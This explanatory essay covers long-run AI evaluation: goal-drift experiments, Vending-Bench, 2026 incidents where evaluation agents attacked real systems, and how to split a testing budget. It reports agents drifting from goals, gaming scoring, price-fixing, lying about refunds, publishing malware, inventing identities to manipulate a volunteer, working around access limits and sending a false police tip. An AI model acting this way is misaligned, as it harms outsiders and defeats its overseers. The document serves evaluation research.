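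All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The more capable models drifted most when the goal was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Adding a few sentences that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal nearly eliminated the drift.

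#### Returning to the original goal

A harder version tested whether an agent could set its goal aside for a while and return to it. The agent's lasting goal was low emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, switch goals, and sell the shares it had bought in polluting companies. Arike and colleagues scored the ten steps after the switch and varied the length of the profit phase, up to 64 steps (more than 90,000 tokens). A second score measured inaction by how much of the portfolio was still in the wrong shares at the end.

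This design isolates length fairly well, because the scored part is always ten steps and only the history before it grows. All the models drifted more after a longer profit phase, but to very different degrees:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. After the longest phases, under added pressure, it failed to sell a small part of what it already held.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right shares when there was no added pressure, but left more and more of the old ones unsold.
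- GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps.

GPT-4o mini showed some drift at every length tested, so a short test would have detected it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift, even in runs of more than 100,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues advised against using the task to compare future models because it had become too easy.

#### Why the agents drifted

Agents may drift because the original instruction is 90,000 tokens back. To test this, the researchers replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Except for Haiku's failure to sell, drift was much lower than after real trading, so distance alone does not explain why agents drift from their goal.

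Another explanation is that the agent copies its own earlier actions. After 64 steps of buying polluting companies, its input contains 64 examples of doing so. The researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced everything the agent had done in the profit phase with a meaningless sentence. The more of these sentences appeared as the model's own output, the higher its drift score was afterwards.

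The report calls such pattern-matching the primary mechanism in one place and the evidence for it "only suggestive" in another. The cautious description fits the results better. Models that drifted in the original experiment also tended to drift after the meaningless sentences, but most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent that answers with gibberish also gets a high drift score because it fails to invest, although it isn't pursuing the wrong goal.

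Finally, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continued a profit phase that the other had begun. GPT-4o mini did better this way, while Sonnet bought some of the wrong shares for the first time. Most individual differences were again not significant, but a later experiment produced the same effect much more clearly.

### Newer models that inherit drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with seven newer models or versions of models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored the portfolio at each moment, so an agent's score could return to zero after a lapse. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted under 30 steps of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

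GPT-4o mini then ran the fund for 30 steps, drifted away from the profit goal, and handed over to a newer model for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally went further. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

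When the history also included a switch of goals after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero. The others invested new money correctly but kept shares they should have sold, much as Haiku had. Most did better after 16 steps than after 32.

Even a history that a model wrote itself can mislead it. In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the original instructions to low emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once.

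The size of the effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in the queue, most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's mistakes, possibly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The takeover results under pressure come from a single run by GPT-4o mini. Ten repetitions show how much the newer models varied after that history, but not how they would respond to a different one.

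### From losing the task to overdoing it

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a longer job, running a simulated vending machine. The agent had to order stock, set prices and pay a fee of two dollars a day. Each task is easy, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than a human who tried the same job, but every model had runs that collapsed. In one, Sonnet assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

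The collapses usually began with a small misunderstanding that the agent then built on. The time at which the context window (the limit on how much text a model can take in at once) filled up was barely related to the time at which sales stopped (correlation 0.167). A run may therefore fail before the window is full, or fill it without failing.

Newer models rarely fail in this way. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned 500 dollars into about 8,000 in a second version of the test, which simulates a year. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, reported that the model had also coordinated prices with competitors and lied about refunds. Anthropic found in a business evaluation that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing after describing the practice as unethical. Goal drift scores would not count this behavior as a failure, because the agents kept their goal for the whole run and abandoned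 only the limits on how to reach it.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity evaluations had attacked real systems. In such evaluations, the agent's task is to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of secret information.

| | Time | Scale | Access | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 to 34 hours per run | Seven runs, each by a single agent | Internet open by mistake | Some targets had become unreachable |
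| AISI | 25–28 July | 10 of 122 runs | Internet open on purpose | Instructions wrong in some runs |
| OpenAI | 7–13 July | About 1,200 agents in contact, 700 in the attack | Agents meant to be isolated from one another | Many were impossible |

Anthropic's runs are the most informative about length because Anthropic has published when each agent left its task.

| Model | Actions in the run | Left its task | What had happened before |
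|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,881 | About action 67 | It had reached the real internet at action 30 |
| An internal research model | 1,329 | About action 770 | Its practice target had shut down after 24 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,074 | Action 1,816 | It had attacked the practice target without success |

A test of Opus 4.7 that stopped after 1,000 actions would have shown the agent working on its assigned target. The agent found a real company with nearly the same name only after about 1,800 actions. The timing of the research model's failure, like the Patriot's, depended on elapsed time. The practice target ran for only 24 hours, and the agent began looking elsewhere when the target disappeared.

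Mythos 5, by contrast, decided on a harmful plan within the first 4% of its run and spent most of the rest trying to carry it out. It eventually published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. A short test that offered the same opportunity could have revealed the decision. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and had no intended solution within its limits.

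As the run went on, however, Mythos 5 became less likely to say that its actions might affect real systems. Researchers later asked it about this at many points in the record. It said they might in up to 88% of answers shortly after the decision, about 15% by action 250, and near zero when it published the software. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of the same evidence alone, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

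The decline wasn't permanent. Long runs exceed the context window, so the surrounding software occasionally replaces the history with a summary. After the second replacement, the share of answers that acknowledged possible real effects jumped to about 40%. Like the vending-machine results, this suggests that the content of the history matters more than its length.

#### Many runs and many agents

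AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. At a rate of 21%, ten runs would have a 90% chance of showing the behaviour at least once, so it was not rare under these conditions. Earlier tests missed it because they had not combined such conditions with such a capable model.

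The runs were not fully separate. One agent left messages on a public website, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Because this material was stored outside the model, a run that began with an empty context could still start from an earlier agent's work.

The same thing happened on a much larger scale at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs how agents found a way to exchange messages on 8 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Agents given impossible tasks tried to trick the automatic scoring, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11 July. The agents reached some milestones that none could have reached alone.

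Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. So the rule-breaking began early, and the agents spent the following days making it work. The elapsed time also doesn't show how long any one agent had been running, because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them joined a project already under way. A tester who ran one agent for five days would have matched the elapsed time, but without the messages, the division of labour or the other agents' discoveries.

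### How much of this was due to length

None of the three incidents was a controlled comparison. The agents had long runs, difficult or broken tasks, and ways to get outside the exercise, and developers had turned off safeguards that block hacking in their public products. AISI lists several of these as causes, along with the lack of live monitoring and of any instruction not to target outsiders. It adds that broken tasks can't fully explain the incidents, since some agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

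Internet access allowed the agents to affect real people, but it doesn't explain why they tried. In Anthropic's later simulations, where no real system was at risk, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In their reasoning during those runs, the agents always correctly treated some part of the situation as fake, so the figure may not carry over to the real world.

Experiments with the recorded runs come closer to separating the causes. In one, Anthropic kept the research model's long history but changed the instructions to let the agent end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Every time, the agent then gave up within four turns of losing its target. Since the history was the same, the different result came from giving the agent an acceptable way to stop.

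Another experiment added a reminder that only systems named in the task were allowed. When the reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 read before a harmful step, it stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 55% of the time one turn after the reminder and 40% of the time three turns after. Without a reminder it never stopped. Three turns is a very short part of a run of nearly 1,900 actions. Once an agent is committed to a plan, a new instruction can lose most of its effect within a few turns, and a tester can observe this without running the agent for another 30 hours.

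The number of runs also matters. Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found six runs with attacks on real systems, or one in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 random runs would have a 4% chance of including one. But four of the six were runs of the same exercise by Opus 4.7, and all six came from exercises built by one partner company, so more runs of other exercises might never have produced the failure.

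#### Failures that nobody noticed for months

Sustained operation also produces more material than people can read. The first scan missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered only in August that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January. The agent had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a software fault prevented it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious.

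Anthropic disclosed milder cases in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that worked around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website, with minimal effects. According to *Fortune* (October 2026), Claude had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police in July, and two months passed before anyone detected and reported it. The delay in detection doesn't show that the agent needed a long run to go wrong. Longer tests would not have helped if nobody had looked at the results.

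Developers have little time for testing before release in any case. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use. The institute cites Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) as acknowledging that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use, and that long runs were hard to test in a short period. A single run like those in the summer incidents can take longer than that review.

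### Starting from a stored history

Testers could avoid the wait, and use much less computation, by giving the model a long existing history and letting it continue for a few turns. In the trading experiment, 64 steps came to about 90,000 tokens, or 1,400 per step. Unless the software stores earlier calculations, the model has to process about 2.9 million tokens in a full run, compared with 90,000 before the first new step in a test that starts from the existing history. Even if it does store them, the full run takes longer because the model has to write every step.

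Replaying a stored history is a good way to study a known failure. Testers can repeat the same moment hundreds of times, change one detail, and see what makes the agent stop. Anthropic learned most of what it knows about its incidents this way.

Starting a test from a stored history is a poor way to estimate how often a failure will happen. The chance that an agent fails by a particular route is the chance that it gets into the situation, multiplied by the chance that it then carries on. Testing from a stored history measures only the second part. If an agent starts to drift in 1% of runs and continues in 80% of those, the true rate is 0.8%, but a test that starts after the drift will give a rate of 80%. The difference can be large in practice, as the models that inherited GPT-4o mini's drift hardly drifted at all when they had written the history themselves.

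Results also depend on which history the tester picks. Anthropic had several models continue the three recorded runs from just before a harmful step, and also tested the models from the beginning in a simulated exercise. The percentages for the recorded runs are approximate.

| Model | Held back: Mythos 5's run | Held back: research model's run | Held back: Opus 4.7's run | Severe harm in a fresh simulation |
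|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 38% | 20–41% | 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 22–27% | 20–41% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 47–49% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% | 33% |

Opus 5 looks perfectly safe in one stored run and completely unsafe in another. Sonnet 5 caused severe harm least often when it started afresh, but it usually went ahead with the harmful action in two of the three stored runs. The fresh simulations aren't conclusive either, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in them. Still, someone who tested only one stored run could have ranked these models in almost any order, depending on the run.

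Anthropic calls such replays an unreliable indicator of what the newer models would do, because another model took the earlier actions and each replay covered a single turn. A model may more readily condemn a plan that it did not make, or continue one that it would not have started. Using the tested model's own histories removes this mismatch, but testers must then run that model at full length at least once, and again after any update that changes its behavior.

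Running the replay for longer only partly helps. The research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 1,000 almost always. If the decision depended mainly on the history so far, the model might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth and would need longer runs to find out.

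A transcript also leaves out whatever the agent changed in the world. In a replay, another model usually has to make up the replies from websites and programs, and these may differ from the real replies. Files, accounts, messages from other agents and a machine that will shut down after 24 hours are part of the situation even if the transcript never mentions them. Testers can reproduce some of this once they know it matters, for instance by shutting down the target after five minutes instead of a day. They still need full runs to cover conditions that nobody has thought of. Anthropic is now adapting its evaluations to include runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and several agents at once.

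## How to divide an evaluation budget

An evaluator with a fixed number of hours has to decide how to divide them between short sessions and long runs. Twenty hours of a tester's time is enough for twenty one-hour sessions on different parts of a model, or for a single 20-hour run, such as a long agent task or a sustained attack on one safeguard.

### Equal value from the last hour

A simple rule from economics is to divide the time so that the last hour spent on each method is worth the same. If another hour of long runs would produce more than the last hour of sessions did, the rule is to move an hour from sessions to long runs, and to repeat this until the two are equal. In testing, an hour's worth can be the number of new kinds of failure it is likely to reveal, with each kind weighted by its severity.

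Suppose failure *i* has weight *wᵢ* and appears in any one session with probability *pᵢ*. After *s* sessions, the expected value of the next one is the sum, over all failures, of

*wᵢ* × *pᵢ* × (1 − *pᵢ*)ˢ

Each term shrinks as *s* grows, because the failure has probably appeared already. The same formula works for long runs if the evaluator divides the result by the number of hours in a run.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) applies the rule to the related problem of measuring a model's average quality as precisely as possible with cheap automatic grades and expensive trusted labels that correct them. The budget is well divided when the last dollar spent on grades reduces the error as much as the last dollar spent on labels. As a check, if uncertainty about the correction makes up 60% of the remaining variance, labels should take up 60% of the spending. Evaluators who compare several models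 with the same labels should buy more of them, because every comparison benefits. This check doesn't work for a search for unknown failures, because nobody can measure the share of failures still undiscovered.

### Two hundred hours

Take an invented budget of 200 hours, which the evaluator can spend on one-hour sessions or 20-hour runs. The model has 12 kinds of failure that can appear in a session, each with a 10% chance per session. Two more kinds appear only in long runs, each with a 30% chance per run. All 14 are equally serious, and for simplicity the long runs reveal only the two late kinds. With *L* long runs there is time for 200 − 20*L* sessions, and the expected number of kinds found is

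12 × (1 − 0.9²⁰⁰⁻²⁰ᴸ) + 2 × (1 − 0.7ᴸ)

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a 0.5% chance per session instead of 10%.

| Long runs | Sessions | Kinds found, 10% per session | Kinds found, 0.5% per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 12.00 | 7.60 |
| 1 | 180 | 12.60 | **7.73** |
| 2 | 160 | 13.02 | 7.64 |
| 3 | 140 | 13.31 | 7.37 |
| 5 | 100 | 13.66 | 6.39 |
| 7 | 60 | **13.81** | 4.95 |
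| 8 | 40 | 13.71 | 4.06 |
| 9 | 20 | 12.46 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

If each session has a 10% chance of finding any given kind, the best split is seven long runs and 60 sessions. The first session finds 1.2 kinds on average, while the first long run finds 0.6 in twenty hours, or 0.03 per hour. Later sessions find fewer new kinds, and from the 37th on, each finds less than an hour of the first long run does. After 60 sessions, there is only about a 2% chance that any of the 12 kinds is still missing. An eighth long run would add 0.05 kinds on average, but making time for it would mean dropping twenty more sessions, which would lose 0.16.

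If each short session has a 0.5% chance of finding any given kind of problem, the best split is one long run and 180 sessions. The first session finds only 0.06 new kinds on average, but the 180th still finds 0.024, slightly more than an hour of a second long run (0.021). Long runs should therefore get the most time when short sessions are very productive at first, because those sessions run out of new problems soonest.

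The best split also depends on what a run costs, so evaluators should count money as well as hours. If an agent works unattended for most of the 20 hours, and computing and the time spent reading the record together cost only as much as five hours of a tester's pay, the best split at 0.5% becomes five long runs and 175 sessions.

### Severity and the chance that late failures exist

The two late failures may be much more serious than the other 12, or may not exist at all. If they are ten times as serious, a long run is worth ten times as much. If there is only a 10% chance that they exist, the run's expected value falls to a tenth. If both are true, the adjustments cancel, and the initial split should be the same as for failures that are certain to exist and only as serious as the other 12.

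| Severity × chance that the late failures exist | Best split, 10% per session | Best split, 0.5% per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 runs, 100 sessions | 0 runs, 200 sessions |
| 0.1 | 6 runs, 80 sessions | 0 runs, 200 sessions |
| 1 | 7 runs, 60 sessions | 1 run, 180 sessions |
| 10 | 8 runs, 40 sessions | 6 runs, 80 sessions |
| 100 | 9 runs, 20 sessions | 10 runs, no sessions |

When short sessions quickly find nearly all the early failures, the evaluator's opinion about late failures has little effect on how the budget should be divided. Even at a value of 0.01, half of the hours should go to long runs, because a second hundred sessions would find almost nothing. When early failures are rare, that opinion can determine whether the whole budget goes to short sessions or to long runs.

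The number of kinds of failure found is also only a rough measure of an evaluation's value. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation, that evaluators with limited resources should begin by asking what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. If one serious failure is enough to delay a release, finding a third failure of the same type adds little, and the hours would be better spent on a risk that nobody has examined.

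### Choosing a split without knowing the rates

One objection is that an evaluator who knew all these rates and severities would hardly need to test. *New paper in Science* (2026), the European Commission's announcement of a study on how much testing is proportionate to the risk, also acknowledges that deciding how much is enough is not straightforward.

Still, the calculation can rule out bad splits. Suppose an evaluator doesn't know whether the chance per session is 10% or 0.5%. Seven long runs would be ideal at 10%, but at 0.5% they would find 36% fewer kinds than the best split. One long run would be ideal at 0.5% and would find 9% fewer kinds than the best split at 10%. Three long runs and 140 sessions would come within 5% of the best result in both cases.

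This works because the totals change slowly near the best split, so a moderate error lowers them only slightly. Real failures also differ in how often they occur. If six of the 12 early kinds had a 10% chance of appearing in each session and the other six had a 0.5% chance, the best split would still be three long runs, though two would do almost as well.

Severity is harder to estimate, because evaluators can use sessions to measure how often early failures occur but not how bad an unseen late failure would be. Someone has to judge that from what the model will be allowed to do. A late failure in an agent with access to bank accounts deserves a higher weight than one in a model that suggests recipes. Two reasonable people may disagree about the weight by a factor of ten. They can't resolve that disagreement with the formula, but they can use it to check whether the disagreement would change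 the plan.

### Sessions first, then campaigns

Evaluators can decide part of the split after testing begins. In a sequential design, they run some sessions, use the results to estimate what more sessions would find, and then decide how to spend the remaining hours. INESIA similarly recommends starting with light tests to see whether any signals are worth examining in depth.

Testers can also use the sessions to choose targets for the longer work. A tester who gets two forbidden answers out of eight has found a promising place for a 20-hour attack. If a customer-service model becomes slightly more generous by the tenth turn, a longer conversation can show whether it eventually ignores the refund rules. But not every campaign should follow such leads. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditing agent summaries of earlier conversations, the agent found some planted behaviours more often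 but others less often.

#### When to stop running sessions

A stopping rule states in advance when the team will move from short sessions to long runs. The team should switch when the next session is worth less than the first long run. In the example, that happens when sessions find fewer than about 0.03 new kinds of failure per hour, or one every 33 hours. Testers can't measure such a low rate in a day or two, so in practice they might use a cruder rule, such as moving on after ten sessions in a row without a new kind of failure.

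The crude rule works badly when failures are rare. If the failure rate is 0.5% per session, the first ten sessions have a 55% chance of finding nothing. A team that then put nearly all of its remaining hours into long runs would miss most of the early failures.

When testers stop finding new kinds of failure, they may have found nearly all of them or almost none. If each kind has a 10% chance of appearing in a session, the last ten of 40 sessions are expected to reveal 0.3 new kinds, compared with 0.5 if the chance is 0.5%. No tester could tell these results apart, but the expected totals after all 40 sessions are very different, at 11.8 and 2.2 kinds. If the team found many failures before new ones stopped appearing, it should move to long runs. If it has found hardly any from the start, it should try different charters or automate the attempts before concluding that short tests have nothing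 more to offer. The Good-Turing estimate can help, but it is very uncertain with so few findings.

The team should write the rule down before testing starts. Otherwise, it could easily stop during a lull because the release date is close, and later describe the lull as evidence that few failures remain.

#### A reserved minimum for long runs

In a sequential design, an evaluator who starts long runs only after the short sessions produce a signal will never look for late failures that give no early sign. To avoid this, the evaluator can set aside budget for some long runs at the beginning and carry them out whatever the short sessions show.

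Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a late failure that would appear in 30% of long runs. After 60 clean sessions, or 6,000, the chance is still 50%. It falls to 26% after three clean long runs and 8% after seven:

(0.5 × 0.7ᴸ) / (0.5 × 0.7ᴸ + 0.5)

One long run is a poor minimum, because it would find the failure only 30% of the time, while three would find it 66% of the time. At least one run should last as long as the longest task that users are likely to give the model. Starting some runs from stored histories can let the reserve cover more tests, although these tests can't show how often an agent gets into trouble by itself.

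In the example, the evaluator could begin with 40 sessions and reserve time for three long runs, which leaves 100 hours to allocate later. If the sessions find ten or more kinds and then stop finding new ones, adding four long runs and twenty sessions gives the best split for that case. If they find only two or three kinds, the evaluator can use all 100 hours for more sessions and still come within 5% of the best result.

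### Many testers or a few

A company with 200 hours for testing could also choose how many people share them, inviting a hundred for two hours each or hiring ten for twenty hours each. Mäntylä and Itkonen's students working under time pressure together found more defects than one student with plenty of time, but a newcomer could have found all of those defects.

Suppose testers who don't share notes are looking for two failures. The first is easy to trigger, but only one person in ten would think to try what triggers it. The second, like the refund sent to the wrong person, depends on a chain of five discoveries that take four hours each on average.

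| Failure | 100 testers, 2 hours each | 10 testers, 20 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| One tester in ten would think of it | over 99% | 65% |
| Takes five discoveries in a row | 2% | over 99% |

*Chance that at least one tester finds the failure.*

Each tester also needs time to get started. If that takes half an hour, the hundred people doing short tests lose 50 of their 200 hours, and the ten doing long tests lose five.

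A company that wants to find both kinds of failure can invite many people for short sessions and then offer longer contracts to those whose reports were most useful. The short sessions also help the company learn who is good at testing a new model, which nobody knows in advance. Some of the testers on longer contracts should work without reading the others' notes, so that one wrong idea doesn't mislead all of them.

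### How much time testers get

There is little published evidence on how to divide testing time. In *Defect Detection Efficiency: A Combined approach*, Rashmi and Suma examined four small projects at a company that makes digital printing products. Testers found 2,696 defects with scripted testing alone and 4,341 in the same number of hours when they spent 10% of the time exploring. The gain ranged from 28% to 239% across the projects.

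These figures are too good to take at face value. If scripted testing kept its usual pace, they imply that the 93 hours of exploration found about 21 defects an hour, compared with three an hour for the scripts. The paper compares the two approaches on the same projects but doesn't explain how the company came to test each project twice, or whether the testers already knew the product the second time. It supports setting aside some time for exploration, but not the figure of 10%.

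Ghazi and colleagues asked a focus group at Ericsson, whose members had 15 to 24 years of experience at the company, to spread 100 imaginary dollars over 17 criteria, such as finding unknown defects or making defects easy to reproduce. The group then rated each of the five levels of exploration from 1 to 3 on every criterion. Multiplying ratings by dollars gave each level a score, and its share of the total became its recommended share of testing time. The recommended share for the two most exploratory levels was 34%, compared with about 20% in the company's current work.

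The scoring method explains much of this increase. Because the lowest rating is 1, not 0, even a level that did badly on everything would receive a fair amount of time. If the testers had rated all five levels the same, the two most exploratory would have received 40% of the time. They received 34%, so the testers rated them below average on what they cared about. The scores also measure each level's general merits, not how much another hour of it would add. Ghazi and colleagues intended the percentages as a basis for discussion, and the percentages are better suited to that than to setting a budget.

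#### The reported cut at OpenAI

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

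If the budget in the invented example is cut from 200 hours to 40, and the chance per session is 10%, the best plan is 40 sessions and no long runs. The evaluator would still find 11.8 kinds of failure on average, only 14% fewer than with 200 hours. A manager who looked at the number of findings might conclude that the cut had done little harm, although the team could no longer find any late failures. Keeping one long run would lower that average by about 0.7.

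Hiring more testers doesn't fully make up for a shorter evaluation period. Forty testers can run 40 sessions in an hour, but they can't speed up a failure that takes five days to develop. A tester with a one-week window also can't repeat the 100 hours of work behind the jailbreak of Anthropic's exchange classifier. Evaluators should therefore plan calendar time separately from working hours and start the longest runs on the first day.

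### Testing before and after the release date

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, in the last few days before its public release. Apollo, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, since companies use their models internally long before they release them. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot examine by testing the model alone.

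#### Bug bounties

A bug bounty extends testing beyond the release date by paying outsiders for each accepted report. OpenAI has long run one for ordinary security flaws. It later added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities, such as hidden text that takes control of an agent (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*).

A bounty is a cheap way to extend testing over time, because the company pays only for results. Outsiders can keep testing while the model and its uses change, but the company doesn't control how long they work or what they look for. A month without reports may mean that the product is safe or that few people tried. Unless the company also estimates how many hours people spent testing, as Anthropic did for its classifiers, it can't infer any upper limit from the absence of reports.

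Small rewards also favour quick finds. The top reward in OpenAI's safety programme is $7,500, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. Anthropic's testers spent about 1,736 hours in total to find one serious vulnerability in the final version of its classifiers. If finding a failure in an OpenAI product took that much work, the top reward would come to about $4 an hour. A bounty therefore can't replace paying people to run long campaigns.

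#### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a similar programme.

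The OpenAI assignments have fixed lengths. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, evaluation or internal use. That is about 4,000 working hours if all six work full time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, in which the nonprofit will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

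Working inside a company can make long runs much cheaper to study, because evaluators can read existing transcripts instead of repeating the runs. Transluce will be able to read many transcripts from training and evaluation runs that OpenAI has already paid for. These transcripts also cover real internal conditions that an outsider might not think to recreate. An evaluator who stays for months can see the model change and revisit earlier findings.

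But a long stay doesn't guarantee deep access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers consider the programme far weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give the findings little weight.

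### What a test report should disclose

The statement "Our testers found no serious failures" could describe an afternoon's work or a year's. A reader needs five facts about the effort to tell which.

| Fact | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Hours, including preparation, and the number of days | Whether anyone had time to learn the system |
| Attempts at each length | How high the failure rate could still be |
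| Longest run | Which late failures the tests could not have revealed |
| Testers' skill and tools | Whether a more capable attacker might do better |
| Stopping rule | Whether the team finished its plan, hit a lull or ran out of time |

A useful statement might read: "Four people with two years' experience of attacking chatbots worked for 230 hours over three weeks, including 30 hours of preparation. They planned 60 one-hour sessions and seven 20-hour runs, and stopped when they had completed them. The longest run had 2,100 turns."

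If none of these tests found a serious failure, a reader could calculate 95% upper limits of about 5% per session and 35% per long run. The second limit is high because there were only seven long runs. The tests could easily have missed a late failure that occurs in one long run out of five, and they could not have revealed one that takes a week to appear. A reader could not see either weakness from the total of 230 hours.

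Evaluators should also disclose their working conditions so that readers can judge how much weight a review deserves. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work for METR "relatively lightweight" and say they relied on a single document. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

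More access can make it harder for evaluators to publish their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Transluce has promised to describe the conditions using the AEF-1 standard and to report which access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

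Some details of a test should stay private. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withhold hazardous test material and information about jailbreaks. The five facts in the table contain neither, so companies have little security reason to leave them out.
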